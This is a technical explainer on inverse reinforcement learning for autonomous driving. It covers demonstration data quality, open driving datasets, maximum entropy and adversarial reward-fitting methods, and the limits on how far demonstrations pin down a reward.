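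In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured how often the recording car followed driving rules in 150 complicated Waymo scenes. It complied with the speed limit 99.5% of the time, stop signs 99.1%, traffic lights 97.8%, following headway 85.9% and sideways clearance 55.0%. The clearance figure probably reflects a strict threshold more than bad driving, and Hajieghrary and colleagues advise recalibrating the thresholds before treating such scores as absolute. They also replaced the surrounding traffic with simulated cars that the replayed car could not react to. Waymo collects this data with its own self-driving cars, although Hajieghrary and colleagues call the recorded driver human, so an engineer would need to find out whether a person or the software was in control before using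 the trajectories as human demonstrations.

These rates cause trouble for constraint inference. An algorithm that looks for states nobody entered will find no safe-distance limit in recordings where drivers are too close 8% of the time. Engineers should therefore take limits from the law where it sets them and use demonstrations to infer the unwritten ones.

### Mixed styles and missing emergencies

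Even lawful drivers differ in style, but most IRL algorithms fit a single reward to all of them. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, describes two resulting problems with simulated drivers. When the data contained equal shares of conflicting styles, the fitted reward could settle on one arbitrarily or swing between them during training. When a minority of the trajectories were dangerous, the reward partly reflected the dangerous intent, and the learned policy collided more often than a safe driver would.

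Emergencies, by contrast, are too rare. If a particular emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, an engineer needs about 3,000 hours of recording for a 95% chance of capturing at least one. Collecting a hundred examples would take around 100,000 hours, more than the roughly 88,000 that Alam and colleagues list for UDRIVE, a large European study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' vehicles.

### Filtering, weighting and separating styles

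The simplest remedy for bad demonstrations is to delete them. Bogdoll and colleagues describe earlier work that scored demonstrations against formally stated rules and learned mainly from those that met a set standard, though only in small experiments. But on real roads, deleting every lane change that left too little room behind would discard about a quarter of lane changes, and probably more in dense traffic, where examples are most needed.

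Filtering can also invalidate the sample-size calculation. If an engineer deletes every run that entered a region, the remaining runs all avoid it because of the filter, so no number of them is evidence that the operators treated the region as off-limits. Engineers should therefore count violations before deleting any runs.

Weighting keeps all the runs but gives the better ones more influence. L2D suits this well because instructors and learners drove the same tasks. If 100 instructor runs have a weight of 1 and 900 learner runs a weight of 0.1, a standard formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted runs gives

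$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{190^2}{109} \approx 331 .$$

The learners still account for 90 of the 190 units of weight. If they share a bad habit, a weight of 0.1 may be too high.

Fitting several rewards makes more sense where drivers differ more in their preferences than in their skill. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared one reward per driver with one shared reward, using recordings of American motorway traffic. The personal rewards predicted the drivers' trajectories significantly better, but fitting them requires enough data from each driver. Multi-intent IRL needs less data per driver because it sorts the trajectories into a few groups and fits a reward to each, though Koev notes that it adds considerable computation.

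Someone still has to choose the machine's style. Koev has the designer specify how much the car should weigh its effect on its neighbours against its own progress, and the algorithm favours rewards that match. In simulation, this steered the policy towards the chosen style but reduced its driving competence.

### Learning from interventions

DAgger can supply the examples of recovery that good drivers' recordings lack, but the expert labels the correct actions without controlling the car, and tends to respond late and then over-correct. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) let the learner drive while an expert watches and takes over when necessary.

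The method also learns from the moments when the expert does nothing. It fits a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, where lower is better, with a threshold $B$ between acceptable and bad:

- While the expert leaves the learner alone, $Q(s,a) \le B$.
- In the last steps before a takeover, $Q(s,a) > B$.
- During the takeover, the expert's action must score lower than every alternative.

The algorithm penalises any score that breaks these conditions, refits on all the data so far, and lets the improved learner drive again.

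Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car driving round a right-hand corner. They marked the last 15 steps before each expert takeover, about 3 m of travel, as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions from 311 samples of expert control, whereas behaviour cloning had not learned to do so after 1,680. A third method needed only 223 samples, but its steering was about 60% jerkier because it copied only the recoveries.

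The human driver kept an average of 0.68 m from obstacles, while the trained car kept 0.40 m. The car learned from takeovers how close to obstacles the expert would let it get, which was closer than the expert chose to drive. An engineer who wants the car to keep the human's distance also needs recordings of the human driving normally.

The timing of takeovers also matters. In simulation, an expert who intervened too readily kept the learner from making the mistakes it needed to learn from, and one who waited too long gave it almost no corrections. In a racing game where the expert program rated similar-looking states very differently, the learner improved quickly at first and then stopped improving. On a motorway, a driver who takes one second to react travels 25 m after the problem appears, so the stretch marked as bad would have to be much longer than 3 m.

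In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned a task from human interventions within 15 minutes. But the learner makes real mistakes while it trains, and a supervisor can correct a small robot far more safely than a car in traffic.

### Staging the near misses

Engineers can also simulate situations that are rare in ordinary driving. *SimScale* (2025) moves a simulated car off its recorded course and generates a response, either by steering back to where the human driver ended up or by using a planner to choose a feasible path. Training on the planner's responses generally worked better. But a program generates both kinds of response, so an IRL algorithm fitted to them would infer a reward function that explains the program's behavior rather than a driver's.

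Staging a situation for human drivers requires a driving simulator or a closed track with soft targets. Drivers in a simulator are in no danger and may take risks they would avoid on the road. Staging still greatly reduces the number of runs needed, because it raises $p$. If a driver without the limit would enter the region on 1% of ordinary drives but on 26% of staged ones, the engineer needs 10 independent clean runs instead of 299. The staged situation should make crossing the limit tempting. For example, the engineer can block the lane so that the quickest way through passes close to a dummy cyclist.

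### What the open data sets contain

An engineer may be able to use existing data instead of recording new demonstrations. *CROWD* is a list of dashcam segments on YouTube, with automatic labels for vehicles and pedestrians. *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (2024) describes nuPlan, a dataset widely used for testing planners. Hugging Face's *LeRobot goes to driving school* gives the size of the L2D dataset. NVIDIA has published a driving dataset recorded on planned trips and another dataset for robots.

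| Data set | Amount | Where | Main contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,282 hours | Three US cities and Singapore | Movements of road users, maps, traffic lights | *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* |
| Waymo Open Motion | 103,354 segments of 20 seconds (574 hours) | Six US cities | Tracked road users, maps | Bogdoll and colleagues |
| L2D | Over 5,000 hours | 30 German cities | Six cameras, pedals, steering, gears, routes | Hugging Face |
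| NVIDIA driving | 1,727 hours | US and 24 European countries | Seven cameras, laser scans, car's motion; radar for about half | NVIDIA |
| NATIX | 5,500 hours, with release in stages | 28 countries | Video from several cameras | *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* |
| CROWD | 36,204 hours | 238 countries and territories | Links to dashcam video, automatic labels | Alam and colleagues |
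| NVIDIA robotics | Over 320,000 trajectories | Not applicable | Robot training trajectories | NVIDIA |

For IRL, the number of hours matters less than what the recordings contain. *CROWD* has about seven times as much driving as L2D but no record of pedals or steering. L2D records both and identifies which drivers were instructors. Licences also matter. The licence for NVIDIA's driving data expires after twelve months and covers only development that uses NVIDIA technology.

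### Splitting the data by driver and place

Before fitting anything, the engineer should set aside test data. Choosing clips at random is a mistake because pieces of the same drive end up in both the training and test sets, and the algorithm can score well because it was trained on almost the same moment. The NATIX study kept each trip entirely in one set. That removes the worst overlap, but the same driver or street can still appear in both sets.

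Splitting the training and test data by driver tests whether a reward describes people outside the sample, and splitting by place tests whether it has picked up local habits or road layouts. *CROWD* provides splits by place and by YouTube channel, though a channel only roughly identifies a driver.

Holding out both drivers and towns greatly reduces the data available for training. Suppose ten instructors each drive in the same ten towns, giving 100 combinations. Holding out two instructors and two towns leaves 64 combinations for training and only 4 in which both the driver and the town are new. In the other 32, only one of the two is new. These can't be used for training, but they can help diagnose errors. If the reward predicts new drivers well in familiar towns but badly in new ones, the engineer should record in more towns before recruiting more drivers.

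## Fitting a reward to demonstrated trajectories

Once the recordings are clean and split, the engineer can fit a reward to the training set. The fit can only weigh the features that the engineer supplies, so the engineer must choose them first.

### Choosing the features and the form of the reward

Most driving rewards include features for progress, comfort and the risk from other vehicles. These have different units, so engineers rescale them before fitting. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) divides each feature by its largest value in the data, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Each weight then depends on the largest value recorded for its feature. If one driver brakes at 8 m/s² when the previous maximum was 4, every other scaled braking value halves, and the weight has to double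 to keep the same penalty for the same braking.

A weighted sum also treats each feature as something to maximise or minimise, whereas drivers often want a particular value. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) recorded pairs of people talking while they drove small single-seat electric vehicles side by side, about 1.4 m apart. Their reward therefore penalises deviation from a preferred distance $d^\star$, using the term $-w\,|d - d^\star|$, and $d^\star$ changes near obstacles.

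Reading the weights of a linear reward can expose problems. For the careful driving style in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the published weights include −0.077 for being in collision, 0.032 for being in the right lane and 0.008 for the middle lane. Leaving aside the terms for distance from the nearest car, a tenth of a second in collision lowers the total reward about as much as a third of a second in the right lane instead of the middle one raises it.

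Extra features cost data. With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng proved that their method comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's total reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta} .$$

For 15 features, 95% confidence and a shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible reward, the worst-case figure is about 19,000 demonstrations. For 30 features, it is about 43,000. The simulated car needed far fewer, just one per driving style. Still, in a separate test on a grid of squares, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when it was told in advance which features mattered.

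A neural network can replace the weighted sum and work from raw measurements. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses one for tasks such as a robot arm placing a dish gently in a rack, because designing features for them by hand takes a lot of engineering. A network can fit the same demonstrations with many more rewards than a short list of weights can, so the method also needs two kinds of regularisation, extra terms in the objective that discourage implausible rewards.

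### Matching the operator's averages

Abbeel and Ng's method rests on a property of linear rewards. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy $\pi$. The policy's expected reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, and for any weights $w$,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| ,$$

where $\mu_E$ holds the expert's totals. A policy that matches the expert's feature totals therefore earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. This is called feature matching.

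The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it looks for the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a noticeable advantage. The engineer then either picks one of the policies by inspection, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 rounds, or mixes several by choosing one at random at the start of each trip.

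A mixture of policies can match the expert's average feature values without matching the expert's behaviour. Suppose an instructor always keeps a headway of two seconds, and headway is the only feature. A car that keeps one second on half its trips and three seconds on the other half has the same average. Adding a feature for the shortfall below two seconds rules out this mixture, because the instructor's average shortfall is zero and only a car that never drops below two seconds can match it.

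### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the arbitrary choice between mixtures. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference beyond what the averages require. If $f(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along trajectory $\tau$, this distribution has the form

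$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau')} .$$

Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The sum $Z$ runs over every trajectory the driver could have taken and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Fitting means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If $\bar f$ is the average of $f(\tau)$ over the demonstrations, their mean log-probability is

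$$\mathcal{L}(w) = w\cdot\bar f - \ln Z(w) .$$

The derivative of the first term is $\bar f$. For the second term, differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\nabla \ln Z(w) = \frac{\sum_\tau f(\tau)\,e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)} = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau),$$

which is the average of the features that the model expects. The gradient is therefore observed features minus expected features:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(w) = \bar f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau) .$$

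If the recorded drivers went faster on average than the model predicts, fitting raises the weight on speed. At the best fit, each feature has the same average in the demonstrations as under the model, so the maximum entropy model also achieves feature matching. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-probability of the demonstrations has no lower local maxima where the search could get stuck.

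For a problem with a manageable number of states, the algorithm is as follows:

1. Compute the average features of the demonstrations, and start from any weights.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task. For each state, add up $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the ways of continuing from there. The share of this total that begins with a given action is the probability of that action.
3. Work forwards from the starting state, using these probabilities to compute how often the model expects to visit each state.
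4. Multiply the visits by the features of each state to get the expected features.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction of observed minus expected, and return to step 2 until the difference is negligible.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data and a road network with more than 300,000 segments. They fitted 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and tested the result on 7,403 held-out trips. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route and 75.3% for maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes each demonstrated route clearly better than its alternatives. Gammelli and colleagues note that margin methods are highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the rest.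 That is less likely when taxi drivers sometimes take poor routes.

### Why chance needs a different formula

Turning left on a road network reliably takes the car left, but overtaking on a country road has an uncertain outcome. Ziebart and colleagues extended their model to uncertain outcomes by multiplying each trajectory's $e^{\text{reward}}$ by the probability of its random events, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

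That assumption can fail when safety is at stake. Suppose waiting behind a tractor has a reward of 0. Overtaking has a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and ends in a crash, with a reward of −30, with probability 0.1. The expected reward of overtaking is −1.2, so a sensible driver waits. The approximate model, however, gives overtaking a weight of $0.9e^{2} + 0.1e^{-30} \approx 6.65$ and waiting a weight of 1, so it predicts that the driver will overtake 87% of the time. A larger crash penalty would barely change this prediction, because the crash term is already almost zero. An algorithm fitting this model to a careful driver's demonstrations would have to use some other feature to account for the waiting.

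Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with the *maximum causal entropy* model, in which the driver cannot know in advance how random events will turn out. For this single choice, the model makes the probability of each action proportional to $e$ raised to its expected reward, so the driver overtakes 23% of the time, and a higher crash penalty reduces that further. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), the causal model simplifies to the original one if the environment is deterministic, and later work used that assumption to extend the method to complex sensor data. Engineers applying such a method to traffic should check whether it assumes a deterministic environment.

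### A fit with three manoeuvres

A small example shows what the gradient does. A driver approaching slower traffic can choose between three manoeuvres, described by peak braking in m/s² and seconds lost:

| Manoeuvre | Peak braking | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The reward is $-(w_1 \times \text{braking} + w_2 \times \text{seconds})$. Because of the minus sign, the gradient with respect to each weight is the expected feature value minus the observed value.

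With both weights at zero, each manoeuvre has a probability of 1/3, so the model expects braking of 7/3 and a loss of 4/3 seconds. Suppose the driver always picks B, with braking of 2 and a loss of 1. The gradient is 1/3 on both weights. One step of size 1 raises both weights to 1/3, which gives A and C a reward of −4/3 and B a reward of −1. The probability of B rises to

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 2e^{-4/3}} \approx 0.41 .$$

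Further steps keep raising it, but it never reaches 1, so the gradient never reaches zero and the weights grow without limit.

If ten runs split into one A, eight Bs and one C, the fitted model must make B eight times as likely as either alternative, so B's reward must be higher by $\ln 8$. Both weights therefore settle at $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The driver's inconsistency determines the size of the weights because it shows how large a difference in reward the driver sometimes ignores.

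Regularisation gives the perfectly consistent driver finite weights too. The usual method subtracts $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ from the mean log-probability. With $\lambda = 0.01$, both weights settle at 2.77 and B has a probability of 0.89. With $\lambda = 0.001$, they settle at 4.66 and the probability is 0.98. These sizes result from the engineer's choice of $\lambda$, so they don't measure how strongly the driver dislikes braking. Ziebart and colleagues describe a more principled choice, a penalty on the absolute size of each weight that is stronger when the estimate of the feature's average is less precise.

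More runs of the same situation would do little to narrow down the ratio of the weights. If the driver always chooses B, we know only that a lost second matters between half and twice as much as 1 m/s² of braking. A different situation can narrow this range. If the driver also prefers braking at 1 m/s² and losing 2 seconds to braking at 3 m/s² and losing half a second, then a lost second matters at most 1.33 times as much. A hundred varied situations therefore usually narrow down the weights more than a thousand similar ones.

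### Too many trajectories to add up

A real car has far more than three options. With five possible actions ten times a second, there are about $9 \times 10^{34}$ five-second action sequences. The backward and forward passes avoid listing them, but they need a table of all the states. Six variables with 100 values each make $10^{12}$ states, and adding another car's position and speed along the road multiplies that by 10,000. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables. Engineers therefore approximate $Z$, and the approximation affects the resulting weights.

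The simplest approach is to generate a few dozen plausible candidate trajectories from the same starting point and sum over them. This produces an ordinary set of weights that any planner can use, but the candidates must be chosen carefully. If the generator in the example above produces A and C but misses B, raising both weights always improves the apparent fit, even for the driver who chose B only eight times in ten, so the weights grow without limit. Finn and colleagues had this problem with small batches of samples and found that they had to add the demonstrations to the candidates.

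Duplicates are harder to notice. If the generator produces A twice and B and C once each, fitting the same ten runs gives weights of 2.31 on braking and 2.54 on lost time, instead of 2.08 on both. The driver now appears to care more about lost time than braking, only because the generator repeated A. Wu and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates.

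Another approach looks only at small changes to the demonstrated trajectory. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximated the reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function, for which the sum over trajectories has an exact formula. If $g$ is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the $d$ action values in the demonstration, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, then

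$$\ln P \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi .$$

The formula scores a reward higher when the demonstration is near a peak ($g$ is small) and the peak is steep ($-H$ is large). For a single braking value $u$ and the reward $-w(u-u_0)^2$, the best $w$ is one divided by twice the mean squared deviation from $u_0$. If a driver's braking averages $u_0 = 2$ m/s², a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² gives a weight of 2, and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² gives a weight of 50.

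This method also yields a reusable reward, and the driver only has to be good locally. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on an indirect route. However, the method ignores distant alternatives. If a driver stays behind a lorry when the next lane is clear, the method learns how they follow the lorry but nothing from their decision not to overtake.

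Wu and colleagues compared several approximations on recordings of cars crossing an American roundabout, with 80 trajectories for training and 33 for testing. The average error, on their measure of distance from the real trajectory, was 0.21 for sampled candidates, 0.23 for the quadratic approximation, and 0.29 when the single best trajectory replaced the whole sum. Guided cost learning, the neural method of Finn and colleagues, had an error of 3.73, but it had no hand-designed features, and 80 trajectories is very little data for a neural network. For cars merging into a busier roundabout, the sampled method gave the real trajectory the highest probability in 63 of 83 test cases, compared with 9 for the quadratic approximation and 4 for the single best trajectory. This comparison favours the sampled method, because they computed the probabilities over its own candidates.

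### Learning where to sample, and adversarial training

Guided cost learning trains a policy to produce the candidates. The best candidates for estimating $Z$ are those with a high reward, but the reward is unknown at the start. The algorithm therefore alternates between improving the reward with the trajectories collected so far and improving the policy under the current reward. It corrects for uneven sampling by dividing each trajectory's contribution by $q(\tau)$, the probability of sampling it:

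$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)} .$$

In the example with two copies of A, the correction halves each copy's contribution and restores the original fit. Earlier methods sometimes left it out, and Finn and colleagues showed that this omission can prevent the algorithm from recovering a good cost function.

The method needs no model of the dynamics because it can collect the trajectories on the real machine. This is practical for an arm moving slowly near a dish rack, but a car would need a simulator. The method produces a cost function and a policy. For complicated tasks with few demonstrations, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy, because the cost function may not be good enough to reuse elsewhere.

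Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces the sum with a classifier that learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner gets a reward for pairs the classifier attributes to the expert. As *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes it, GAIL matches how often the expert and the learner visit each state and take each action there, which is a stricter test than matching a few feature averages. But when the match is perfect, the best possible classifier gives every pair a 50% chance of being the expert's, so its output no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. GAIL therefore yields a policy but no reusable reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) groups GAIL with other methods of imitating actions and treats IRL as a separate category.

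Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the classifier so that a reward remains when training ends. The classifier has to take the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's own policy. Since the classifier already knows how likely the learner is to take each action, the function $f$ has to account for what the expert prefers. AIRL then splits $f$ into a reward and a term for how promising each state is. Rahmani and colleagues describe the aim as a reward that transfers to environments with different dynamics. They also point out that such a reward can rank trajectories that another program has generated, which is how the driving planner DriveIRL uses one.

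*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) used AIRL, an adversarial method, to model human drivers and found that the original method tends to give negative rewards, because the classifier can usually tell the learner's actions from the expert's. If the classifier gives the learner's actions a 20% chance of being the expert's, the reward is $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.4$ at every step. The learner then scores better by crashing, since a crash that ends the simulated trip after one step gives a total reward of about −1.4, while driving properly for 100 steps gives about −140. The study had to change a constant in the reward that the original method sets to zero.

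The reward also changes whenever the policy does, which can make training unstable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) classifies Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum entropy IRL as implicitly adversarial for this reason, and proposes an alternative that limits how much the reward can change in each update.

### One reward per driver on a Los Angeles motorway

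Huang and colleagues used sampled candidates to compare personal and shared rewards. Their data came from the NGSIM dataset and covered 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640 m stretch of US Highway 101. Cameras recorded nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second. The positions were noisy, so Huang and colleagues smoothed them over two-second windows.

For each five-second scene, they generated up to 33 candidate trajectories. Each candidate ends in the current lane or an adjacent one, at a speed within 5 m/s of the starting speed, in steps of 1 m/s. Polynomial curves join the start to the end smoothly. A simulator then plays out each candidate. The surrounding cars follow their recorded paths unless the candidate leaves one of them too little room, when a standard car-following formula makes that car brake.

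The reward is linear, with eight features:

- speed
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and forward jerk
- risk from the car in front and from the car behind, each computed as $e^{-\text{headway}}$
- collision
- the braking that the manoeuvre forces on other cars

Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because that gave more accurate predictions than learning it. If some candidate trajectories crash and no recorded driver does, each step of the fit makes a learned penalty larger. At −10, even the worst simulated collision is only about 22,000 times less likely than the same trajectory without one, so the penalty is a strong preference rather than a hard constraint.

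They selected 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and cut each vehicle's trajectory into 50 clips. They fitted a separate reward to 35 random clips from each vehicle and tested it on the other 15. For comparison, they also fitted one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. To measure error, they took the three most probable candidates and recorded how far the closest one ended from the car's true position after five seconds. The average errors on the test clips were:

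| Version | One reward per driver | One shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.07 m | 2.68 m |
| Without the feature for braking forced on others | 2.20 m | 3.41 m |
| Surrounding cars do not react | 2.15 m | 3.17 m |
| Surrounding cars follow a forecast, not the recording | 2.32 m | 2.72 m |

Standard formulas for car-following and lane changes gave an error of 4.50 m, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 m. But each of these methods made only one prediction, while the learned rewards were used to make three.

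The random split may also have made the personal rewards look better than they are. Each vehicle spent only 50 to 70 seconds on the stretch, so its 50 five-second clips must overlap heavily. A new clip starts about every second, and roughly nine in ten test clips share more than three and a half seconds with a training clip from the same car. A stricter test would train on the first half of each drive and test on the second.

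When the surrounding cars did not react, the fit to the training clips improved slightly, from 1.57 m to 1.53 m for personal rewards, but the test error got worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that cars on fixed paths make some reasonable lane changes look like crashes, which removes alternatives that the driver really had. A car on the road has no recording of what nearby cars will do next, so it has to rely on a forecast. Using a forecast increased the error by 0.25 m for the personal rewards and only 0.04 m for the shared reward.

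Fitting one driver's reward took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor. Huang and colleagues warn that the reward only scores their candidate trajectories and may not work for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy can find trajectories unlike any of them. *HAD-Gen* (2025) used nearly the same method, with a linear reward and polynomial candidates, to generate varied simulated traffic. It rated the risk of each driving behaviour from its headway and time to collision.

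The length of the candidate trajectories is another assumption, since a driver may look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) used data from 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game, which earlier researchers had analysed with AIRL, and considered planning horizons from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

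### Fitting to the planner's own candidates

Morales and Ferreri generated candidate trajectories with the planner that would later use the reward, so they fitted the reward to the same choices the planner would have. Ten pairs of drivers recorded 409 minutes of driving in an office corridor, half of it with cones as obstacles. At each sampled moment, the planner generated candidates, and Morales and Ferreri treated the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice. They scored the candidates against the other vehicle's recorded movements so that prediction errors would not distort the reward weights.

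The fit used 900 moments. The drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, so Morales and Ferreri took a quarter of the sample from moments below 0.6 m/s. Without these slow moments, the reward would have contained no information about how undesirable standing still is. They kept the weights nonnegative and applied a small penalty on their squares, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

To test whether the reward carried over to new people, they refitted it ten times, leaving out a different pair of drivers each time. On a scale where 1 is the top of the ranking and 0.5 is chance, the left-out drivers' choices averaged 0.898, and no pair scored below 0.848. The mean log-probability of those choices was −3.36, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.5%, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. On the full data, weighting all the features equally achieved about 70% of the improvement over guessing,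 so most of the accuracy came from choosing and scaling the features rather than fitting the weights.

The data also caused errors in the fitted reward that were not apparent from its good ranking score. A governor limited the vehicles to 1.24 m/s, so drivers could not show a preference for going faster, and the preferred speed estimated from the recordings was too low, at 1.09 m/s. Morales and Ferreri set it to the governor's limit instead. The drivers also alternated every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal, 0.65 m apart sideways, and riding side by side, 1.41 m apart. A reward with one preferred distance could not represent both, and in simulation the vehicles settled at about 1.16 m.

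Several weights in the finished planner differ from the fitted ones. The fit evaluated each choice separately, so it could not detect problems that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or one of them spinning on the spot.

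## What the demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

With unlimited recordings of one driver on one road, an engineer would know exactly how often the driver takes each action in each state. Infinitely many rewards would still fit those frequencies, so a reward can predict the driver's choices perfectly and be wrong.

### Changes to the reward that leave the driving unchanged

If the driver always takes the best action, a reward of zero everywhere fits any driving, because it makes every action equally good. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes another family of rewards that fit, which assign any positive number to the action the driver took and zero to the others. The maximum entropy model makes equally good actions equally likely, so it excludes the zero reward for anyone who doesn't drive at random.

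The model still does not determine the scale of the reward. It makes the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the driver can expect after taking $a$, and $\lambda$ measures how inconsistent the driver is. Multiplying both the reward and $\lambda$ by ten does not change the predicted driving. In the example with three manoeuvres, the weights on braking and lost time were 2.08 because the fit assumed $\lambda = 1$. Weights of 20.8 with $\lambda = 10$ fit just as well.

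A planner that uses only the learned reward makes the same choices at either scale, but the scale matters once an engineer adds a term by hand. A collision penalty of 10 outweighs 4.8 m/s² of extra peak braking with the first weights but only 0.48 m/s² with the second, so a car using the second weights would hit something rather than brake 0.5 m/s² harder. The value of $\lambda$ also depends partly on what the sensors record. A rear camera could lower it by recording what prompted some of the driver's seemingly random choices.

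The third change, *potential shaping*, is harder to spot. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a long trip, the potential added at each step cancels the one subtracted at the next, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every plan from the same starting state loses this amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

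Two states are enough to check this. Suppose a driver is either far from the car ahead or close to it, chooses the next state at each step, and discounts future rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$. The original reward is 1 for each step that begins far away. The potential is 10 when far and 0 when close.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Far, stay far | 1 | 0 |
| Far, close up | 1 | −9 |
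| Close, open the gap | 0 | 9 |
| Close, stay close | 0 | 0 |

A driver who starts far and stays there forever earns 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. Closing up for good earns 1 and −9, and closing up and then reopening the gap for good earns 9.1 and −0.9. The original total is always 10 higher, so staying far is best under both rewards. But the original reward describes a driver who values the gap itself, while the shaped one describes a driver who cares only about changes in it.

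Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The driver's action probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because they add up to one in each state. That leaves $n$ free values, one for each state. For any choice of $v$, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

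reproduces the observed policy $\pi$ exactly.

### What happens when the traffic changes

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the machine will work in the same environment where the engineer recorded the driver. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the driver follows the maximum causal entropy model, any reward that fits the driver perfectly ranks all policies in that environment in the same order as the driver's own reward. If the engineer instead assumes that the driver is strictly optimal, the learned reward has the same best policies but may rank the others differently.

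Shaping causes problems when the dynamics change, because most learned rewards depend on the state and the action, not on what happens next. In the table, the shaped reward would give 9 for trying to open the gap, even if the attempt fails. Suppose that in heavier traffic half of these attempts fail because another car fills the space. Under the original reward, staying far is still best. Under the shaped reward, staying far yields 0, while repeatedly closing up and trying to open the gap again yields 21.7. The car would therefore tailgate to collect reward, although the shaped reward fits a driver who never tailgated.

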